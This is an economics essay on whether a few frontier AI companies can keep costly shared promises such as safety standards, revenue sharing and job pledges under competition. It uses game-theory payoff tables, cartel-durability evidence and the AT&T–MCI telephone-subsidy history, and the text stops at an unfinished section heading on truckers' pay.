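# Whether a few large AI companies can keep shared promises to the public that competition would break

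## What the bargain is and why competition threatens it

A few companies, known in the industry as frontier firms, build artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and SpaceX, which makes Grok. Economists call such a market an oligopoly, meaning that it has so few sellers that each must consider how the others will respond. These firms can promise the public things that cost them money, such as common safety standards, a share of revenue, or pledges on jobs. Keeping the promises is harder, because any one firm could gain by breaking its word while the others kept theirs.

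OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in July 2025, when it was about to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Unlike a faulty chatbot on a company's own servers, a model like this can't be withdrawn once others have copied it. About a week before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the team needed more time for safety tests and had no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Gizmodo reported that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 the same day, an open-weight rival with strong coding skills and a lower price than ChatGPT. Other Chinese developers released open models before the month ended. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, in August.

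OpenAI's published tests give an idea of what such work involves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company already rated below its "High" danger level, and this helped persuade OpenAI to release it. The tests gave the public a useful answer, but OpenAI bore the expense and Moonshot reached developers first. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. Gizmodo reported talk among developers of a technical fault found just before launch, and the software developer Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI was holding back until it could clearly beat the Chinese models. Either would make the delay partly ordinary product work, though waiting put OpenAI at the same disadvantage whatever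 the reason.

A promise of this sort often rests on an implicit bargain. Firms give the public something costly, and in return officials and voters refrain from breaking the firms up, taxing them heavily or regulating them closely. This is an understanding, not an enforceable contract. Firms pay for the promise out of rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep a firm in the business and usually comes from limited competition. Competition threatens the bargain because new sellers can reduce the rent and existing firms can defect, which means breaking a shared promise while the other firms still keep it.

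### The three promises

Under common safety standards, all the firms would test, monitor and secure their models to an agreed level before training or releasing them. This takes computing power, staff and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some figures. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks, its largest planned run was still on hold, and its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so its owners bear the cost. The safety work benefits anyone an escaped or misused model could hurt, including the other AI companies. A firm that quietly skips it saves computing power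 and, more importantly, gains time. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Revenue sharing is simpler. A firm gives part of its sales revenue to the public, perhaps through a fund or a dividend. Its shareholders bear the cost, along with its customers if the firm can raise prices. A firm with $40 billion in annual sales that pledges 3 percent gives up $1.2 billion a year. If it stops paying, it can spend that money on data centers, researchers' salaries or undercutting a rival that still pays.

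An employment pledge commits a firm to keep, retrain or compensate workers whom AI could replace. The firm pays wages it could save by breaking the pledge, while the benefit goes to the workers and the places where they live. But most of the jobs that AI might displace are at the AI companies' customers, not at the AI companies themselves. To protect those jobs, a frontier firm would have to restrict what it sells, and a rival could then make the sale.

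### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this kind of temptation a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs. Both therefore inform, and both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

Here is a version with two AI firms and a safety standard. The numbers are illustrative and represent billions of dollars of yearly profit. Each firm starts with 6, and keeping the standard costs it 1. A firm that breaks the standard while the other keeps it ships sooner and takes 2 from its rival. Each breach also makes an accident more likely. An accident would drive away customers and bring harsh new rules for the whole industry, so each breach costs *both* firms 2 on average.

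| | Firm B keeps the standard | Firm B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the standard** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 6 |
| **Firm A breaks it** | A earns 6, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B keeps the standard, A earns 6 by breaking it and 5 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A earns 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the standard whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both break it and earn 2 each when they could have earned 5 each. This can happen even if neither firm is wicked or short-sighted. The table covers a single round, and firms that meet repeatedly have more ways to hold each other to a promise.

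People in the industry describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international way of slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead takes a similar view in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). He points to a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused, and none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has since said that it would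 expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is roughly what one would expect from a firm that prefers the top left corner of the table and fears the top right.

Some events in 2026 fit the table less well. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So OpenAI slowed down with no assurance that its closest rival would. Then in November Anthropic announced its six-week delay, also alone, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, because the stock had been trading for only eleven days. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also mentions rumors over the preceding weekend that the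 company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have moved investors on their own. Still, a firm can evidently hold back for a few weeks without a collapse in its standing.

In an earlier episode, Anthropic lost business but gained goodwill when it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. In the table, a defector takes 2 from its rival, but how much it would take in practice is an open empirical question. The amount may be small for a short delay and very large for a long one.

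### Two kinds of promise

Members of a price-fixing cartel face the same temptation, since each would like to undercut the agreed price and sell more. But a cartel enriches its members at their customers' expense, so they have profits to protect and a reason to punish any member that cheats. Members of a public bargain give something up instead. If one firm stops paying into a public fund, the others may be more inclined to stop paying too than to punish it.

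The distinction can be unclear in practice. An agreement to delay new models for safety also restricts what customers can buy, as cartels do, and Felstead warns that an American court might rule it illegal for that reason. Motives can be unclear too, because a firm that asks for costly safety rules may want the safety, the barrier to smaller rivals, or both.

Whether the firms have something of their own to protect depends on the promise. The safety standard in the table prevents a disaster that would hit both firms, so both are better off if both keep it (5 each) than if both break it (2 each). Revenue sharing prevents no such disaster, but the other effects are the same: keeping the promise lowers a firm's payoff by 1, and a firm that breaks it alone takes 2 from its rival.

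| | Firm B pays its share | Firm B stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pays its share** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 3, B earns 8 |
| **Firm A stops paying** | A earns 8, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Breaking the promise is again the better choice whatever the other firm does. But here the firms also prefer the outcome in which both break it, because each gets 6 instead of the 5 it would get if both kept it. They therefore aren't in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. They have no joint interest in solving the problem, and better communication or more trust between them would not help the public. The promise is purely a transfer, and firms will keep it only if breaking it brings a penalty. With these numbers, the penalty on a firm that stops paying has to exceed 3, the sum of the 1 it saves and the 2 it takes from its rival.

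The same arithmetic shows how large a shared danger must be to deter breaches without a penalty. Each breach of the safety standard inflicts a loss of *L* on each firm, which was 2 in the first table. A firm that breaks the standard gains 3 and loses *L*. If *L* is above 3, a firm keeps the standard out of self-interest, even when its rival does not. If *L* is below 0.5, the firms earn more when both break the standard (6 − 2*L* each) than when both keep it (5 each). Between 0.5 and 3, they face a dilemma, because each gains by breaking the standard but both earn less if both break it than if both keep it. A safety measure that protects only outsiders, and whose breach does not harm the industry, is a transfer like revenue sharing, however much good it does.

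A penalty can also move a promise from one kind to the other. Suppose Congress would respond to any one firm's breach by taxing the entire industry. That loss would enter the table in the same place as the accident did, and every firm would have a stake in the others' good behavior. When the implicit bargain works, it works this way, because the firms share the public's tolerance and any one of them can lose it for all. But firms are still tempted to defect unless the shared penalty outweighs what the defector gains.

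### Three answers

Some people think a small number of firms can restrain themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) explains how Amodei's version of this idea, the "Race to the Top", is supposed to work. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that after a few such messages, the other companies take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. In the terms of the tables, a company recovers part of what it loses by behaving well.

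There is some evidence that one company's example can lead another to follow. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman soon said OpenAI would match the commitment. Promising to match a commitment is easier than carrying it out. Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, however, that people who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that the bar for any decision that risked falling behind seemed disturbingly high. Amodei also asks for legislation rather than relying on example alone.

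Others hold that only law can make companies keep these promises. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who sit inside banks by pointing out that the government requires bank supervision and backs it with large fines. Evaluators who depend on the industry for their pay, or who hope to work in it later, would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, has argued that the race might never have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. OpenAI similarly wrote in June 2026 that democratic governments, and not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A statute would change the payoffs directly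 by penalizing each firm that defects. It would also remove most of the antitrust risk, since obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

The remaining answer is that a few protected firms are not good for the public. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, draws on the history of Western Union, which came to dominate the American telegraph. In the 1880s it charged 38 cents to send ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. Federal and state attempts to restrain it mostly failed or strengthened its position. Frazier wants public data and shared computing power to help more AI developers compete, so that buyers who care about safety can choose developers that provide it. On this view, heavy regulation is part of the problem. The Washington Examiner opinion piece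 *Anthropic Armageddon* also argues that only wealthy companies could afford the independent testing that Amodei wants.

Buyers' choices put strong pressure on AI companies to prevent harms that buyers feel, such as a model leaking their data or botching their work, but much weaker pressure to prevent harms to strangers. Frazier concedes that having many labs at the frontier may make the worst cases more likely, including loss of control over a model and the theft of its weights. Frazier accepts that risk, believing the alternative is certain stagnation and the capture of regulators by the firms they regulate. Someone who agrees will see little point in helping the frontier firms keep their side of an implicit bargain, because they will want to eliminate the economic rent that pays for it.

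## When rivals keep a shared promise

A firm that faces the same rivals year after year has to weigh what it gains by breaking a promise today against what it loses once the others respond. Economists first analyzed this tradeoff for price-fixing cartels. The same analysis applies to a promise about safety or revenue, though the result can be very different.

### The condition for keeping a promise

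The simplest way for rivals to hold each other to a promise is a trigger strategy, in which each firm keeps the promise as long as all the others do and abandons it for good once anyone defects. Let *C* be a firm's yearly profit when everyone keeps the promise, *D* its profit in a year when it alone defects, and *N* its yearly profit after the promise has collapsed. The firm's choice also depends on its patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ. This is a number between 0 and 1 equal to the value today, in dollars, that the firm places on a dollar of next year's profit. A firm that can borrow and lend freely at 25 percent interest has a discount factor of 1/1.25, or 0.8.

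A firm that always keeps the promise earns *C* every year. In today's money, that is worth

*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C*/(1 − δ)

A firm that defects earns *D* this year and *N* in every later year, which is worth

*D* + δ*N* + δ²*N* + … = *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ)

Keeping the promise pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this into *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*D* + δ*N*, and solving for δ gives

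δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

The fraction divides what a firm gains in the year it defects by how far its profit then falls when the promise collapses.

Suppose *C* is 10, *D* is 16 and *N* is 8, in billions of dollars. The threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the promise is worth $50 billion and defecting is worth $48 billion, so it keeps the promise. With a discount factor of 0.7, keeping the promise is worth $33.3 billion and defecting is worth $34.7 billion, so the firm defects. A discount factor of 0.75 corresponds to an interest rate of 33 percent, so with these numbers even a rather impatient company would keep the promise.

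The threat of retaliation also has to be believable. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out that retaliation deters cheating only if the other firms would still want to carry it out after a defection. A trigger strategy is usually believable, because a firm that expects its rivals to abandon the promise does better by abandoning it too. Safety promises may be an exception, because a company that believes a standard prevents a disaster might keep following it after a rival has cheated. A rival that expects this has less to fear from cheating.

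### Slow detection

So far the other firms have responded after one year. If they take *T* periods to notice, the defector earns *D* in each of those periods and *N* only afterwards. The same steps as before then give

δ*ᵀ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

The threshold is the same, but the discount factor raised to the power *T* must now exceed it. Take a company with a quarterly discount factor of 0.95, which is about 0.81 a year. The threshold is still 0.75, because quarterly profits are all a quarter of the yearly ones. If detection takes five quarters, 0.95⁵ is 0.774 and the promise survives. If it takes six, 0.95⁶ is 0.735 and the promise fails. The company is just as patient, but a defector can now collect its extra profit for long enough to make up for the collapse.

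How long a broken promise is likely to go unnoticed depends on the promise. A missed payment into a public fund would show up within about a quarter, but a safety team that cut its testing short could go unnoticed until something went wrong.

A promise is also weaker if firms rarely get a chance to punish a rival for breaking it. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Large, infrequent orders gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting the others and delayed any punishment for doing so.

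### When patience is not enough

Now suppose the promise is expensive and brings the firms nothing in return, like revenue sharing in the earlier example. *C* is now 7, while *D* is still 16 and *N* is still 8. The threshold becomes 9/8, or 1.125. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so the firms won't keep the promise however patient they are. They earn more after it collapses than while they keep it, so the threat of collapse doesn't deter them from breaking it.

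An outside penalty, such as a tax on the whole industry, can change this by lowering *N*. The table gives the discount factor the companies would need to keep the promise under various yearly penalties.

| Yearly penalty on each firm after collapse | Profit after collapse (*N*) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.13 (impossible) |
| 1 | 7 | 1.00 (impossible in practice) |
| 2 | 6 | 0.90 |
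| 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.56 |

The penalty has to last, and the firms have to expect it to. A single angry hearing in Congress would hardly lower *N*, nor would a tax that the firms expect to lobby away within a year.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord contains no penalties. Its audits might shorten the detection delay, but the accord itself does not lower a firm's profit after a collapse.

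### The number of firms

The standard result on how the number of firms matters comes from price competition. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost and share a total profit of π, so each earns π/*n*. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and earns π for one period. A price war then reduces every firm's profit to zero. Putting *C* = π/*n*, *D* = π and *N* = 0 into the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*n*.

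Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain the agreement, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Each additional firm reduces the share that a loyal member earns and increases the share that a defector can take from the others. Equivalently, the agreement survives at interest rates of up to 100 percent with two firms, 50 percent with three and 25 percent with five.

These figures probably exaggerate the temptation to break a promise in AI. A company that did so couldn't take the whole market overnight, because it wouldn't have enough computing power and many customers would hesitate to switch. But limited computing power would also make it harder for the other companies to punish it, so the overall effect is unclear. The general result, that a promise is harder to keep when there are more companies, is more reliable than the exact thresholds. In Gan's model of AI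 development, where companies compete on speed instead of price, each company also races harder as the number of companies grows.

### Secret cheating and false alarms

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret cheating was the main threat to any cartel. In Levenstein and Suslow's summary of his view (*What Determines Cartel Success?*, 2006), firms agree to restrict output, some secretly sell more, a price war breaks out, and eventually the firms try again. Stigler thought large customers increased the threat, because a firm gains more by secretly undercutting its rivals when a single order is worth a lot. The Defense Department was one such customer when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI, though neither company did anything in secret.

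In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter gave a different explanation for the same price wars. They argued that firms might start one even though nobody had cheated, because they couldn't be sure of that, and that the threat of a price war kept them from cheating the rest of the time.

Ivaldi and colleagues work through a simple version of this idea. Two firms sell the same product at an agreed high price, and each sees only its own sales. Demand occasionally disappears by chance, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether there was no demand or its rival undercut it. If the firms never responded to zero sales, either could undercut the other and blame the market. So they agree that whenever a firm sells nothing, both will cut prices to cost for a fixed number of periods and then return to the high price.

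The price war has to be just long enough to deter cheating, because a bad period will sometimes start one when no firm has cheated. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 10 percent chance of a bad period, a price war of two periods is enough. If the chance of a bad period is 30 percent, the price war has to last five periods. Above 37.5 percent, no price war is long enough to deter cheating, so the agreement can't work.

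AI companies would have the same trouble telling whether a rival had broken a promise. A rival that suddenly releases a much better model may have skipped safety tests, or its researchers may have had a good idea. A price war at least gives customers lower prices for a while. But if AI companies drop a safety standard because they suspect a breach, they expose the public to the danger the standard was supposed to prevent, even though the rival may have kept its promise.

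### Why cooperation is possible but not assured

Meeting the condition on δ doesn't guarantee that firms will cooperate. If every firm expects the others to break the promise, each does best by breaking it too, and the expectation comes true. Everyone keeping the promise and everyone breaking it are both equilibria, meaning that no firm can do better by changing its own behavior alone. Patient firms have many other equilibria as well. In price competition, they can sustain any level of profit between zero and what a monopolist would earn. AI companies could similarly settle on OpenAI's figure of 20 percent for the computing used for monitoring, or on 5 percent, or on nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economists have no good way to predict which equilibrium an industry will end up with.

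Trust matters as well as incentives. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and shows in a model that when detection is slow or trust is low, two firms can keep racing forever even though both would rather stop.

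Firms that can't talk openly may also settle for less than they could achieve. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) studies firms that expect one another to match a price increase but have no shared understanding of who should raise prices first or by how much. Prices rise, but not to the best level the firms could have sustained. Safety promises that spread by example, as Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators did, may have the same weakness, because each time one company has to go first and guess how far the others will follow. Direct talks would help, as far as antitrust law permits them.

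### How long real cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century onward. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, and about five years was typical. Many cartels broke up in less than a year, and others lasted for decades. In a set of 19 industries that historians and economists had examined closely, the median was six years, but a few very durable cartels raised the average to 14. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

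*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven and a standard deviation of 5.8. Just under a tenth lasted two years or less. Of those that lasted more than five years, a third lasted more than ten.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how long cartels last. Most known illegal cartels were caught by an authority, and one that collapses after a few months may never be noticed. It can also be hard to say when a cartel has ended. Sugar producers formed seven between 1926 and 1978, none of which lasted more than five years. These could be seven failures of the kind Stigler described or, as Green and Porter might see it, one long effort with interruptions. Still, cartels don't seem unusually fragile compared with new businesses.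 In one study that Levenstein and Suslow cite, about 60 percent of new American manufacturers left their industry within five years.

Secret cheating ended fewer cartels than we would expect from Stigler's argument. In the 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, quarrels over how to divide the business ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In larger samples the share is 24 to 59 percent, but that includes open disagreements as well as cheating.

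Antitrust authorities ended almost 80 percent of the 81 recent cartels. Even then, the underlying cause was sometimes economic. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc reported its cartel in the feed additive methionine in return for leniency. By then Monsanto, a rival outside the cartel, had taken away most of the cartel's power over prices. Rhône-Poulenc did not report its methylglucamine cartel, whose two members still controlled the entire world market.

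### What the successful ones did

Cheating may have rarely caused cartels to fail partly because successful cartels worked hard to make it visible. Seven of the 19 industries sold their product through a joint sales agency, so that no member could offer a secret discount. Several European cartels sent their figures on orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company that combined them and sent the totals back. Cartels with many members usually relied on a trade association, which may explain why they did not always break up sooner than small ones, even though the formula for the number of firms suggests they would. In one American sample, 64 percent of the cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52 percent of the smaller ones.

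The citric acid cartel of the early 1990s had two levels. Senior executives, known as "the masters", set the broad terms, and lower-level managers, "the sherpas", ran the cartel day to day. The members exchanged sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its quota in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from one that had sold less than its quota. The cartel could therefore correct an imbalance without deciding whether anyone had meant to cheat.

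Compensating members who lose sales seems to work better than punishing cheats. About a third of the 81 recent cartels had some way to compensate members whose sales fell short of their allotted share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to break up. This doesn't prove that retaliation destroys cartels, since a cartel already in trouble has more occasion to retaliate, but it does suggest that retaliation works better as a background threat than as a routine practice. American sugar refiners seem to have understood this in the 1920s and 1930s. Their trade association, the Sugar Institute, met weekly and let accused firms argue their innocence. Outside the South, members either ignored violations or matched them without starting a general price war.

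The benefit of sharing information is hard to measure, because the cartels that share it may be the ones that expect trouble. Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. In a simple comparison, cartels that exchanged information and made transfers based on it lasted no longer than the rest. When Zhou used language differences between the firms to correct for which cartels chose to do this, the results were consistent with the practice making cartels last longer.

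Many groups of firms needed practice before they could hold a cartel together. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894 with better controls than earlier attempts. Their next cartel, formed in 1906, lasted 50 years. AI companies may not have that much time to learn how to keep a shared promise.

### How well AI companies fit the conditions

All of this evidence comes from firms protecting their own profits, so it applies more to a safety standard that prevents a shared disaster than to revenue sharing.

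Some features of the AI industry favor cooperation. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and they watch each other constantly and can test a rival's model on the day it comes out. The market is also growing, which makes future profits larger relative to what a company could gain by breaking the promise today. If all the profits in the earlier example grow by 20 percent a year, a company with a discount factor of 0.7 behaves as if its discount factor were 0.84, and the promise holds where it would otherwise have failed. In practice, though, fast growth also attracts new competitors and makes the future harder to predict. One study of British industry found that cartels were most common in markets with moderate growth.

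Contact between the companies is of limited use because their most important decisions are large and infrequent. A company may start only a few major training runs a year. The American electrical equipment makers who rigged bids in the 1950s had a similar problem. For switchgear, which customers ordered often and in small amounts, they took turns winning contracts according to a formula based on the phases of the moon. The formula didn't work for turbine generators, where one order could be worth a year's sales, and the companies had to keep negotiating.

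The companies' patience may also be less steady than their long-term ambitions suggest. Levenstein and Suslow found that changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels, but that a member close to bankruptcy was a serious threat. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, showed theoretically that colluding firms sustain lower prices and profits when their discount factor, the weight they give to future profits, fluctuates, even if its average is unchanged. An AI company that needs investors to pay for its next data center could become much less patient if those investors lost interest.

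Secrecy is a bigger problem, because AI companies develop and use models internally before they release them, and rivals can't test a model they don't know exists. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats this as a delay in detection that makes a slowdown harder to sustain. In the earlier example, the promise survived a delay of five quarters, but that example assumed that a defector's advantage disappears once the others respond. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one or two quarters of undetected work could put a company well ahead, and it would still be ahead after the others found out.

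Rapid technical change weakens a promise even if nobody hides anything. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a breakthrough will settle the competition, regardless of who kept the promise. The firms then have less reason to protect future cooperation, because it may never happen. A yearly discount factor of 0.81 in effect becomes 0.73, just below the threshold of 0.75. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that regulators needn't worry as much about collusion in markets driven by innovation, but the same effect would also make AI companies less likely to keep a costly promise to the public.

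The companies are also unequal. If two firms sell the same product and one has only 10 percent of the market, the smaller firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.9 to resist undercutting the other, because it has a small share to lose and the rest of the market to gain. A firm with lower costs or a better product is also hard to discipline, because it would do fairly well even if the agreement collapsed. Unequal firms also find it harder to agree on terms. When the US government briefly allowed many industries to fix prices in the 1930s, pasta makers couldn't do it because the large companies had much lower costs than the small ones. AI companies could easily have a similar argument over a safety standard. A rule that reserves a fixed share of computing power for safety may be tolerable for the leader but seem ruinous to a company trying to catch up.

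The condition is hardest to meet when a defector gains a lasting lead. In the original example, *C* is 10, *D* is 16, and a defector earns 8 a year after the collapse. If it earns 9 because it is still ahead, the discount factor needed to deter it rises from 0.75 to 0.86. If it earns 10, the threshold reaches 1, and no real company is that patient. Above 10, defecting pays even if the others notice immediately and retaliate forever.

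Gan's model illustrates how strong this motive could be. In the model, companies share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever develops highly capable AI first. In the main scenario, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common limit on research. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions, and it falls to 69 percent in a scenario with a lower starting risk.

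No one knows how valuable a lead in AI would be. Companies have often caught up with each other within months, which suggests that the first to break a promise might not stay ahead for long. But their behavior depends on what they believe about the next lead. A company that expects many more rounds of competition has a reason to protect its reputation and its rivals' cooperation. If its executives come to think that the next training run could decide the contest, they will expect rivals to have little chance to punish them for breaking the promise.

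## How new entrants drain the profits that pay for a bargain

Even if every frontier firm kept the shared promise, customers could still buy from a company that never made it. Among the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow examined closely, new competitors ended far more cartels than cheating did. In AI, an outsider is any firm or open-weight model that competes with the frontier firms but isn't covered by their promise. It might be a Chinese developer, an American company with a cheaper product, or a free model that a customer runs on its own computers.

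### The premium over outsiders

Suppose a company wants an AI model to fix a fault in its software. The best outsider charges $6 for the job, which just covers the computing. A frontier model is more reliable, so the company would pay up to $10. The $4 difference is the frontier firm's premium. If running the frontier model also costs $6 a job, the firm has only the premium to cover everything else, including a promise to the public. It can afford a promise that costs $1 a job. A promise that costs $5 would push the price to $11, and the customer would choose the outsider.

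More generally, let *p* be the outsider's price, *v* the premium, *c* the frontier firm's running cost and *k* the cost of the promise, all per job. The frontier firm can't charge more than *p* + *v*, so it can afford the promise only if

*k* ≤ *v* + (*p* − *c*)

In the example *p* and *c* are equal, so the promise can cost no more than the premium. That limit is higher for a frontier firm that can run its model for less than the outsider charges, and lower for one whose running costs are above the outsider's price.

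The firm also has to earn back what it spent on training. If that takes $2.50 a job, only $1.50 of the premium is rent, which still covers the $1 promise. Suppose a better open-weight model then appears, and the customer will pay only $3 more for the frontier model. That leaves 50 cents after training costs, which is too little to pay for the promise. Nobody has cheated, and greater patience wouldn't help. The firm could draw on its investors or its training budget for a while, but then it might not be able to pay for its next model.

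An agreement among all the frontier firms lets them spend more on their promises, but the gap between their models and the outsiders' limits how much. If one firm adds $1 to its price alone, customers can switch to another frontier model that is about as good, so the firm may have only a few cents to spend. If all the firms add $1, a customer who wants to avoid the charge has to accept an outsider's weaker model.

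Customers also differ in how much they will pay for the better model. A bank might pay $20 and a student $6.50, so a price increase drives away the student first. Some promises raise the premium, because buyers will pay more for a model that doesn't leak their data. But a promise to delay releasing models can reduce the premium directly, by giving outsiders time to catch up.

### How MCI undid the telephone subsidy

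For much of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System provided nearly all long-distance and most local telephone service in the United States. Regulators tolerated the monopoly and in return expected cheap local service, even where it was expensive to provide. Long-distance profits helped pay for it.

The subsidy worked through accounting rules. A line to a house carries both local and long-distance calls, and it costs about the same however many calls the household makes, so regulators had to decide how much of that cost long-distance callers should pay. After the Second World War, they gradually assigned more of it to long distance, where new technology was cutting costs, so that local bills could stay low. By the early 1980s, interstate calls made up roughly 8 percent of the use of local lines, but revenue from them covered about a quarter of the lines' fixed cost. Economists disagree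 about how much of this was a subsidy, because there is no single correct way to divide the cost of a shared line. AT&T also charged the same for a given distance on busy and quiet routes, although calls on busy routes cost it much less.

This made the busy routes attractive to anyone who could enter them without taking on AT&T's other obligations. MCI, a startup founded in 1963, wanted to build microwave towers between Chicago and St. Louis and lease private lines to businesses. AT&T objected that MCI would skim off the profitable traffic and leave Bell to serve everyone else. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the plan four to three in 1969, and MCI opened the route in 1972. In 1975 MCI introduced Execunet, which let customers dial into its network and call ordinary telephones in other cities. The FCC ordered MCI to stop because Execunet was regular long-distance service.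 A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977, noting that the commission had never decided that a monopoly over this service was in the public interest.

The next fight was over what MCI should pay toward the local network. Under an interim agreement negotiated in 1978, the new carriers started at about 35 percent of AT&T's contribution and would pay more as they grew. The discount had some justification, since their customers got poorer connections and had to dial more than 20 digits. But it made AT&T's *k* nearly three times MCI's. AT&T could keep the old subsidy only as long as its customers would pay that much extra for better connections and a familiar name.

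AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984 to settle a federal antitrust suit, so a single company could no longer use long-distance revenue to subsidize local service. The FCC made all long-distance carriers pay for access to local networks. In 1985 it also introduced a monthly charge on each home line that rose from $1 to $3.50 by 1989. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then required every interstate carrier to contribute on equal terms to an explicit fund for universal service, which supports rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 91 percent in 1983 to about 94 percent in the late 1990s. Universal service survived the loss of the monopoly because the government replaced the hidden subsidy with charges that AT&T's rivals also had to pay.

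Outsiders also weaken the new charge, which applies to revenue from interstate and international calls but not to broadband internet service. As customers moved online, the FCC had to raise the rate from under 6 percent of covered revenue in 2000 to more than 36 percent in 2025.

A public fund that only the frontier AI firms paid into would resemble the old Bell subsidy. Lawmakers could copy the 1996 solution by charging every seller of AI services, including companies that run open-weight models for customers. They would find it harder to charge a business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, because that business isn't buying the service from anyone.

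### What deregulation did to truckers' pay

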